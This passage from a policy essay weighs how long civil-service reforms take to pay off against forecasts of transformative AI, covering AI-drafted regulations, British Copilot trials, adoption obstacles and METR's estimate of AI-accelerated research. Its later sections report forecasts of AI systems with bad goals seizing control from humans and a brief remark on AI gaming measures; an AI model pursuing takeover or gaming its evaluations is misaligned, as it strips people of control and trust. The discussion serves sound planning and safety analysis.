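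Brazil's mayors also replaced staff quickly, and their schools got worse. The results probably differed because of what the old staff knew and how the government chose the new ones. An experienced head teacher is valuable to a school, and many of the replacements in Brazil got the job through politics. Much of what a Georgian traffic officer had learned was how to collect bribes, and a recruit could learn the legitimate work fairly quickly.

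Georgia could also manage for a few weeks with hardly any traffic police, whereas a benefits agency that dismissed all its claims examiners would leave people without money while it trained new ones. Georgia's method suits agencies whose staff do more harm than good, and rich countries have few of those.

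## Whether AI itself shortens the lag

The delays described above come from administrations in which people did all the work. AI could shorten them by speeding up reform tasks, such as drafting rules or screening applicants. It could also raise output without replacing staff. Or it could take over the jobs that a reform was meant to improve, making the reform irrelevant. So far AI has saved officials some time, but paperwork accounts for only a small part of the wait in most slow reforms.

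### Drafting rules in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules usually take months or years to write. At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the legal text seemed to be missing.

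Even good drafts would save less time than this suggests. Schedule Policy/Career took sixteen months to come into force, and only about three of them passed before the government published its proposal. Most of the rest went on public comments, the final regulation and the president's order. If AI had cut the first three months to 30 days, the reform would still have taken about fourteen months.

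AI can also help agencies review public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. But US law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and a court may overturn a rule if an agency can't show that it did its own reasoning.

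The hard part of many rules is deciding what they should do. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* describes a consumer-finance rule that took seven lawyers and economists more than a year. Repealing it would bring a much stricter statute back into effect, so officials would have to decide how to handle that before drafting anything. AI can help them analyse the options, but someone still has to choose one and defend it.

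It is not yet clear how courts will treat rules written with AI. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, so opponents can't tell which ones to challenge, which may prevent some lawsuits for now. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If rules take longer to defend as a result, the delay could exceed the time AI saved in writing them.

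A political decision can save just as much time without any AI. In October 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations promised to cut its maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 if the rule being repealed was plainly unlawful, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. The centre's director, who once ran that office, worried that the analysis would become less rigorous.

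### Screening applicants and replacing old software

Agencies are also allowed to use AI more widely in hiring. In August 2026 OPM told them that using it to write job announcements or evaluate applicants is not usually "high-impact", a label that would require extra testing and monitoring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), avoiding the label depends partly on an official independently reviewing the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that AI recommendations could strongly influence hiring decisions without the extra testing and monitoring.

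Faster screening would not shorten the wait between an accepted offer and the first day of work. AI might help more by improving hiring choices than by speeding up screening. For example, it could have helped the Department of Homeland Security properly assess every applicant for its cybersecurity jobs. But applicants can use AI too, which makes take-home essays and tests less informative.

Software may offer bigger savings, because some reforms cannot start until an agency replaces an old computer system. In a British trial of AI coding assistants, government engineers reported saving 56 minutes a day, about an eighth of their working time. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* adds that they may have overestimated the saving. If programming took up half of a two-year project, cutting programming time by an eighth would finish the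 project about six weeks sooner. Newer AI can do much more of the programming, so the saving could now be several months. The agency would still have to move its records, check that people get the right payments and shut down the old system safely.

AI could also read an agency's manuals and list every approval that a claim has to go through, which might take a team of analysts months. The list would make it easier to see which approvals to drop, but someone with the authority to drop them would still have to do it.

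### Time saved in the British trials

The best evidence on whether AI raises output without replacing staff comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The largest trial gave it to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). In a press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, the government presented this as almost two working weeks a year.

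Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. The figure is based on officials' own estimates, and only 7,115 answered the survey. They were probably keener on the assistant than most licence holders, since just 2% of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the past month. If everyone who did not answer had saved no time, the average would have been about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between nine and 26 minutes.

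The Department for Work and Pensions published a more careful study in January 2026, comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 officials who did not have the assistant. DWP (2026) estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But many of the users had volunteered, and the department took no measurements before the trial, so the users may have been faster to begin with. The times were also self-reported. All the users worked in central offices, so the trial provides no evidence about staff in jobcentres, who would have to deal with a sudden rise in unemployment.

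The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) subtracted from its estimated time savings any time that staff spent on outputs they never used, or on tasks they did only because they had the assistant. For data analysis, this reduced the average saving from two hours per task to 36 minutes. The researchers also watched eleven people do set tasks. Those with the assistant summarised reports better and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for those without it, but they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this.

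The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without the assistant had not noticed any improvement either. However, productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so it may have missed a gain. Some staff spent the saved time on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

Unlike Fenizia's study of Italy's benefits offices, none of these evaluations counted how much work whole offices finished. A government could learn more by giving an assistant to a random half of its claims offices, then comparing the two groups' weighted output and error rates. It would need to test policy work separately. The Government Digital Service reported that policy staff struggled to use the assistant when a subject required nuance or sources disagreed, and the business department's legal and policy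 staff also found it less useful.

The trials tested the AI of late 2024, and much more capable systems are now available, so the measured time savings are probably lower than what AI could save in 2027. The trials are better evidence of how quickly officials start using a new tool. By the end of the first month, 83% of licence holders in the large trial were active users. Once an agency has bought and approved an assistant, its staff could start saving time within weeks, which is faster than almost any management reform with a measured effect.

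### From pilots to normal use

US agencies are using AI more widely, but many of their projects are still at an early stage. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Brookings think tank, counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were at the pilot stage or earlier. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses. The count leaves out the Defense Department, and part of the increase is probably due to clearer reporting rules.

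Individual use is further ahead. Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*, reports that more than 70% of OPM's staff already use large language models. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, cites a State Department official who estimates that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, or roughly 24 minutes a day. This is close to the British figures, though it is only one official's estimate.

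### When the job changes before the reform works

AI can change a job before a hiring reform has had time to change who does it. At the Transportation Department's demonstration, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee took this to mean that staff would end up proofreading. If that happened, an exam designed to find good drafters would select people for a job that had largely disappeared.

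Suppose a new exam takes effect at the start of 2028 in an agency that replaces 6% of its staff each year, and AI takes over most of the work at the start of 2035. By then, exam recruits would hold about 35% of the posts. The agency would never get the remaining 65% of the expected benefit. It could get less if managers stopped filling vacancies because they expected AI to do the work. An agency of 1,000 people that lost 6% a year and hired nobody would have 734 left after five years, none of whom had taken the exam.

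Staff cuts could change how jobs are done before AI is reliable enough to take them over. An Agriculture Department official told a conference in October 2026 that having a person check AI's work was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal permissions and continuous monitoring. Will reports that an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved.

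Other reforms would remain useful. An agency can change its exam to test whether applicants notice errors in an AI's work. If fewer officials remain, each may have more influence, especially those who control the AI systems. Hiring them on merit, and protecting them if they refuse an improper order, could then matter more than it does today. Targets for individual output are more likely to become obsolete, because they would mostly measure the AI's output.

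### Steps that AI does not remove

Making one step faster has little effect if the other steps take most of the time. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, calls the result "faster inefficiency" and gives the example of federal retirement claims. OPM could use AI to extract data from scanned files, but it keeps the original papers underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where staff still have to find and handle them. The total time would barely fall. In general,

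new total time = time on steps AI cannot speed up + (time on other steps ÷ how many times faster AI makes them)

If a claim takes 100 days and AI makes 20 days of the work ten times faster, the claim still takes 82 days.

Lewis also argues that AI able to run government without much human guidance is very far off. That is a risky forecast when AI is improving so quickly. Her point about permission is stronger because it does not depend on what AI can do. An agency can legally use any AI system only within the agency's own powers, budget and security rules.

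Getting the money alone can take almost two years. According to Brookings, agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. An agency that decided in December 2026 to buy a new AI system would have missed the normal start of planning for fiscal 2028. If it waited for the next cycle, the money would arrive in October 2028, 22 months after the decision. It could move sooner by using existing funds or a special technology fund, if either had enough money.

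Security approval can also delay a system, and a major change to the system usually requires another assessment. This suits software that changes rarely, but AI suppliers may release several new models in a year. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new service may also need six to nine months to get permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act. These delays could leave a pilot out of date before the agency can expand it.

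Access to data takes time as well, because agencies hold sensitive records under different rules and have not digitised all of them. AI can read scanned forms, but someone still has to authorise one agency to share them with another. Accountability is also harder to automate, because an official has to be able to explain on appeal why someone was refused a benefit, even if an AI system recommended the refusal.

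Political agreement may be the hardest step to speed up. Vaintrob suggests that AI could help legislators find compromises by combining information from many groups. This could be useful when people want to agree but cannot see how. It would have been less useful in Britain in 1854, when many ministers did not want open competition.

### Adopting too slowly, or all at once

If a government leaves these obstacles in place, it may fall behind the companies it has to oversee. Vaintrob argues that the gap tends to widen because, as AI improves faster, an agency that stays two years behind falls further behind in ability. The government might never catch up, leaving it unable to check dangerous AI systems or respond to a crisis. Alternatively, a crisis or a sudden change in priorities might push it to adopt AI in a hurry, with too little testing. By then the systems would probably be more capable,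 so mistakes could do more harm, and there might be fewer suppliers to choose from.

Vaintrob therefore recommends steady adoption now. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that governments which adopt technology gradually have fewer failures. Early adoption could also make officials overconfident, as Vaintrob acknowledges. Since the essay appeared in April 2025, reported federal use of AI has grown quickly. The Transportation Department's general counsel said of the new rules, "We want good enough," and the department's plan suggests that a government can also rush without a crisis.

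To prepare for a late rush, Vaintrob proposes emergency teams of outside AI experts who could join the government at short notice, along with tools and procedures that agencies could adopt quickly. But officials would need to approve the people, buy or license the tools, grant access to data and train staff in the middle of the crisis, and these are the steps that make adoption slow.

A better version of the proposal would finish most of these steps beforehand. An agency could sign agreements to borrow named experts, complete their security checks, approve a small set of tools and run an exercise once a year. This administrative reform would have its own enactment lag, but it needs far fewer people than a new hiring system. The agency would also have to renew the checks and replace the tools as AI improved, and emergency plans are easy to neglect in quiet years.

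Faster adoption could also make governments dependent on a few companies. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave this information. Vaintrob warns that suppliers could use their position to escape oversight. Even without pressure from a supplier, a government that relied on its AI to pay benefits might hesitate to restrict it. Vaintrob suggests looking for ways to separate officials' incentives as buyers of AI from their incentives as regulators. In-house experts would also help, because they could move work between suppliers.

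The government can also end a relationship with an AI supplier suddenly. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In August, in one of the company's legal challenges, a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to Techdirt's *administrative procedure act*, a page of articles about that law. An agency that had built its work around one company's AI could have to repeat purchasing, security approval and testing after such a dispute.

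### Which stages are likely to shrink

AI will probably save weeks or months on drafting, job descriptions and screening, and perhaps more on exam design and software. It will do much less for a reform that depends on turnover. Suppose AI brings a new hiring system into force in March 2028 instead of June. If 6% of staff leave each year, people hired under the new system would fill half of the posts in 2039 either way.

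Changes to how agencies manage existing staff could benefit more from AI, because preparation makes up a larger share of the lag for these changes. AI could help build systems like the one that tracked public purchases for the trial in Punjab. It could also check many more benefit decisions for errors than human auditors can, so an agency might detect an improvement sooner. People would still need to check a sample of the decisions, particularly if AI had helped make them.

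Simplifying procedure becomes more valuable as AI gets faster. If a draft takes 20 minutes, nearly all of the delay comes from approvals, purchasing rules and getting access to data. A government that removed unnecessary steps now would get faster work from its current staff and could adopt better AI sooner.

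## When the important decisions about AI may be made

Even with AI's help, a hiring reform that began today would produce most of its benefit in the 2030s. Whether that is too late depends partly on when transformative AI arrives and partly on whether officials will still have important work afterwards.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasters often give dates for different events. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The earlier is a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means that an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The later is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

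The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a slower forecast in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two older forecasts in the table come from Ord's essay for Forethought.

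| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2050 |
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo's team | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
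| Kokotajlo's team | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI that improves itself so fast that it surpasses any human expert | 10–20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

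Kokotajlo's team abruptly shortened its AI timelines between August and November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, the whole team thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much.

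Some others who expect fast progress are less sure about 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

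None of these milestones is quite the same as transformative AI. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while unemployment offices still worked much as they do now. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. AI could spread much faster than either, but a reform would still have some time beyond the earliest dates in the table.

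### What changed people's minds in 2026

The biggest influence on Kokotajlo's team was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

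A doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, so

pace of progress = growth in computing power + growth from better methods

Suppose each used to supply half of the pace. If the total doubles and computing power grows no faster than before, the contribution from better methods has to rise from a half to one and a half, or threefold. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

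progress in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling progress without more computing power for experiments would therefore take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, but raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

But the starting number is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4, the same formulas give a little over three times as much labour. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

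Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

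The companies' own measures are consistent with this. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its AI, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But researchers could spend seven times as much without getting seven times as much done.

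Patel was also impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Williams adds that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

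### What sceptics answer

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. AI is much easier to train in mathematics and programming because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Ord argues that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics.

Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and many conjectures are valuable mainly because they lead to new theories. AI companies are looking for methods that work, which they can test by training a model and measuring the result, so an AI that tried thousands of unoriginal ideas could be very useful to them.

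But someone still has to choose what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a critic argues that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel suggests several that would be hard to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These might test learning well, but it is less clear that they would show whether an AI gives sound advice.

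METR published some evidence for the sceptics on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update found that AI was still improving exponentially on some tasks but was weaker on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Advising a minister is more like these tasks than like proving a theorem, so AI may be slower to match senior officials than to match programmers.

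Erdil's main concern is that the fastest forecasts assume, on too little evidence, that AI can keep finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026) takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, and he thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large acceleration. But he thinks the shortage could still slow progress later, so he considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster, "far from inevitable".

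### How wide a forecast should be

Ord favours a broad distribution that gives real weight to both early and late dates, because well-informed experts disagree so much. Every forecast in a 2023 collection by the research group Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years long.

Ord does not think uncertainty lets a government plan for whichever date it likes. If a town had a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption next year, the mayor couldn't reasonably plan as though there would be none. A government can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up either, because that will probably happen only once the events are under way. By then it would be far too late to begin a reform that takes four years to have any effect.

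A good reply to Ord is that the experts who disagree have not been equally reliable. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the Olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. If the people who expect late dates have made the larger mistakes, giving everyone's forecast equal weight will produce too late a date.

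This is a strong reason to move a forecast earlier, but a weaker reason to narrow its range. When AI will transform the world depends on laws, wars and investment as well as on what AI can do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the technical predictions in a well-known scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 held up, but most of the political ones did not. The AI Futures Project's sudden change in November is also a sign of how uncertain these forecasts are. Its model had predicted progress that was too slow, but a team that was so surprised within three months could be surprised again.

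Ord gave only about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and made that estimate before the Millennium Prize result and METR's study. A government planning a reform today should probably assume a higher chance for the next five years. It should also give substantial probability to the late 2030s and beyond, where Erdil's median lies. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about 2027, also thinks a plan is bad if it has no fallback in case events take longer.

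### Decisions before and after arrival

Trevor Levin argues in Multiplier that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI. People often treat the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline instead, and give no weight to a reform that pays off a year later. Some of the important decisions have probably happened already. Others will come just before or after the development of AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that period, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and protect civilisation.

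Levin therefore proposes giving each period a "decision importance", which is the share of all consequential decisions about AI expected to fall in that period, weighted by how consequential they are. Levin attributes the figures in the table's middle column to Greenblatt. The right-hand column gives Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord divides by US presidential term.

| Period | Share of decision importance (Greenblatt) | Chance that AI arrives (Kokotajlo) |
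|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 28% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 35% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 13% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 24% |

On these figures, there is a 63% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2032, but 60% of the important decisions come after that. The columns come from different people, so differences of opinion could explain some of the gap. But Greenblatt also expects AI early. Levin reports that Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

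The figures for decision importance are rough. Greenblatt endorsed "something like" them in a conversation, and nobody can check them against a record because there is no agreed way to count important decisions. His estimates of automation dates are from spring 2026. Since he expected a much smaller speed-up than METR found, he might now move some of the importance to earlier years. Levin also weights each period by leverage, meaning how much difference a given effort would make in that period, which favours early work.

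The 40% after 2036 could come about in two ways. AI might arrive late, which would give a reform begun in 2027 a decade or more to improve the civil service first. Or AI might arrive early but leave many important decisions for later, in which case the reform would be useful only if the civil service survived the transition and kept some influence. A government would want to know how much of the 40% belongs to each case, but Greenblatt's figures do not separate them.

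### Work that officials might still do

If AI arrived early and elected governments stayed in charge, they might need capable officials for a long time. One large job would be distributing the gains from AI, which could make some companies and investors extremely rich while many people lost their wages. The questions for a June 2026 episode of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* included how to tax and redistribute that wealth, and how countries that do not help to build AI could get a share.

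Whatever the answer, someone would have to collect the tax and make the payments. A tax authority would need to value unfamiliar assets and work out where a company earned its profits from AI. A benefits agency might have to pay people it had no records for. If a government sent a monthly payment to 50 million people, with a 1% error rate half a million of them would get the wrong amount.

New laws would also need administrators. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. Governments would probably enforce such an agreement by inspecting data centres, tracking chips and investigating companies suspected of cheating. These tasks need technical experts, as well as people who can hire inspectors, write clear rules and defend decisions in court. A successful pause would also delay more powerful AI, giving slow reforms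 more time to work.

Emergencies could also continue for years after transformative AI arrives. Officials might use AI to help plan an evacuation, but residents would still have to trust the people telling them to leave.

All this work would last longer if the transition were gradual. Ord suggests that by 2035 unemployment could be above 10% even without transformative AI, and that the public might accept AI laws that seem impossible today. Officials could then face important decisions for years before and after transformative AI arrives.

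### Why officials might have little influence

A civil service can't use its abilities if humans have lost control. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of powerful AI from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo expects AI with bad goals to be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. In that case, human decisions would matter very little soon after powerful AI arrived, and a reform that didn't improve the civil service until 2035 would be worthless.

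Humans could also keep control without ordinary officials having much say. A president might settle the main questions with a few advisers and the heads of AI companies. Those companies might become richer than most governments and know far more about the technology. Military and intelligence agencies might take over other decisions for security reasons. The civil service would then carry out what others had decided. Its competence could still matter a great deal to someone waiting for a government payment, but have much less effect on who controls AI.

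Finally, governments might replace most officials with AI, and a hiring reform would then lose most of its value. Some officials might stay because the law or the public required a person to be responsible for decisions such as taking away someone's benefits. How much they mattered would depend on whether they had the power to overrule the AI, and the time and knowledge to do it well.

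## Calculating what a late payoff is worth

A planner can combine the payoff lag, the risk of failure and the uncertain date of transformative AI in a single calculation. The answer will be rough because several inputs are guesses, but the calculation helps show which guesses matter.

### The formula

The calculation starts with the chance that the reform succeeds, multiplied by the size of its full effect. The next step is a reduction for lateness. The planner divides the future into periods, gives each a weight for how much good administration would matter then, and multiplies each weight by the share of the full effect in place during that period. The last step is to subtract the cost of disruption, which the government pays even if the reform fails. As a formula,

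expected value = p × S × Σ (w × f) − D

where p is the chance of success, S the size of the full effect, w the weight of a period, f the share of the effect in place during it, and D the cost of disruption. The weights add up to 100%.

The sum Σ (w × f) is the reform's coverage. Coverage is 100% if the reform works fully from the first day, and zero if it starts working only after everything important has happened.

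Beliefs about AI mainly affect w, and beliefs about how governments work affect the other inputs. Two people who disagree about whether a reform is worthwhile can use the formula to find out whether their disagreement is about AI or about government.

The formula treats success as all or nothing, although reforms often meet some of their goals and miss others. A planner can allow for this by using a smaller S.

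### Three reforms begun in January 2027

Suppose that a government could start any of three reforms in January 2027. All three would bring the same improvement, but they would take two, six and ten years, with no benefit before then. They would therefore take full effect in January 2029, 2033 and 2037. Each date is the start of a US presidential term, so the calculation can use the forecasts by term from the previous section.

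One way to set the weights is to assume that a reform is useful only if it is in place before transformative AI arrives. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the two-year reform would have a 72% chance of being in time, the six-year reform 37%, and the ten-year reform 24%. The ten-year reform would therefore have to bring three times the improvement to be worth as much as the two-year reform.

Slow reforms score better when decisions are weighted by importance. Using Greenblatt's weights, the three reforms cover 85%, 60% and 40% of the total weight, so the ten-year reform needs to bring only about 2.1 times the improvement of the two-year one to be worth as much.

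The two methods give different results because of how they treat the years after AI arrives. The first leaves out a reform's benefits in those years, and the second overstates them if officials have lost their influence. If officials still mattered in only half of the cases after 2036, the ten-year reform would cover 20% and the two-year reform 65%, so the ten-year reform would need to bring 3.25 times the improvement to be worth as much.

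Kokotajlo's forecast is also out of date. If the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right and nobody slows AI down, even the two-year reform would be in time in at most 35–65% of cases, below 72%.

### Extra weight for the early years

In Multiplier, Levin gives two reasons, both from Greenblatt, for thinking that leverage, the difference a given effort makes, is higher if AI arrives soon. First, the problem is more neglected, since few people work on it now, while in a slower world many more would join, including world leaders, and existing projects would have time to produce results. Second, the work is easier to aim well, because people who expect powerful AI soon can make a good guess at which companies will build it, with which techniques and under which political leaders.

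Levin therefore multiplies the weight of the years before 2029 by three, leaves 2029–2036 unchanged and multiplies the years after 2036 by one third. This changes Greenblatt's weights for the four periods from 15, 25, 20 and 40 to 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives new weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

| Time to full effect | In place before AI arrives (Kokotajlo) | Decision importance covered (Greenblatt) | Covered after leverage (Levin) |
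|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 72% | 85% | 56% |
| 6 years | 37% | 60% | 32% |
| 10 years | 24% | 40% | 13% |

With leverage, the ten-year reform has to produce about 4.4 times as much improvement as the two-year one to be worth the same. The six-year reform has to produce 1.75 times as much, compared with 1.4 times without leverage.

Levin gives the example of a person choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy and going straight into a job. The degree would make the person 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036, but they would do no work in 2027 and 2028. By decision importance alone, starting work at once scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45). Adjusting for leverage changes the scores to 87 for starting at once and 61 for the degree. Levin therefore concludes that it is better to start work immediately, even if the person is less effective.

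A government faces a similar choice when it takes its best managers off urgent work to design a new hiring system. But the multiplier of three doesn't affect the choice between reforms. None of the three reforms is working before 2029, so extra weight on those years reduces the coverage of all of them in the same proportion. The multiplier of one third on the years after 2036 causes the whole increase from 2.1 to 4.4. If that multiplier were one half, the ten-year reform would need to bring 3.25 times the improvement, and if it were two, less than 1.6 times.

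The weight on the years before 2029 does matter when choosing between reform and something that works immediately. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) is an extreme case. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence could be early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and urges most people without technical skills who work on AI safety to choose projects that could pay off within 6–12 months. Suggestions include pressing AI companies to pause or slow down and lobbying California's government to make them do so. If 90% of the weight fell before 2029, a reform that takes two years to pay off would cover only the remaining 10%, and one that takes ten years would cover even less.

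A successful pause in AI development would give later years more weight in the calculation, making slow reforms more valuable. However, work on a pause and work on civil-service reform may compete for the same ministers' time.

### Do these multipliers fit government reform?

Levin says the multipliers are very rough and may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation that publishes Multiplier. He thinks the arguments for larger differences between early and late years are about as good as those for smaller ones.

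There are other reasons to doubt that they suit civil-service reform. One more AI safety researcher has good reason to start now, while the work is neglected, because many others may be doing it later. But a tax office that makes fewer mistakes is no less useful when more people worry about AI, and it might be more useful, since new laws would give it more to do.

The argument about aiming the work well also applies only partly to civil-service reform. A researcher who studies how to control today's AI systems may find the work obsolete in ten years. The usefulness of a good exam for case officers or a faster purchasing process depends much less on which AI company is in the lead. General competence loses some value if AI changes officials' jobs, but improving it does not require a correct guess about the technology.

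On the other hand, the government might need competent officials soonest if a crisis came in 2028 and left it only weeks to respond. Officials' mistakes could then do great harm. It is hard to say whether a multiplier of three is right for that case, because a few political leaders might make nearly every decision in so short a crisis.

### Forethought's analysis of leverage

A more detailed treatment suggests that leverage depends on what a planner is trying to achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates two ways of doing good:

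value of preventing takeover = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Takeover here means AI systems seizing control from humans. In each formula, the second factor describes how the rest of the transition goes. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group of people would seize power instead, and improving the future is worth less if AI is likely to take over anyway.

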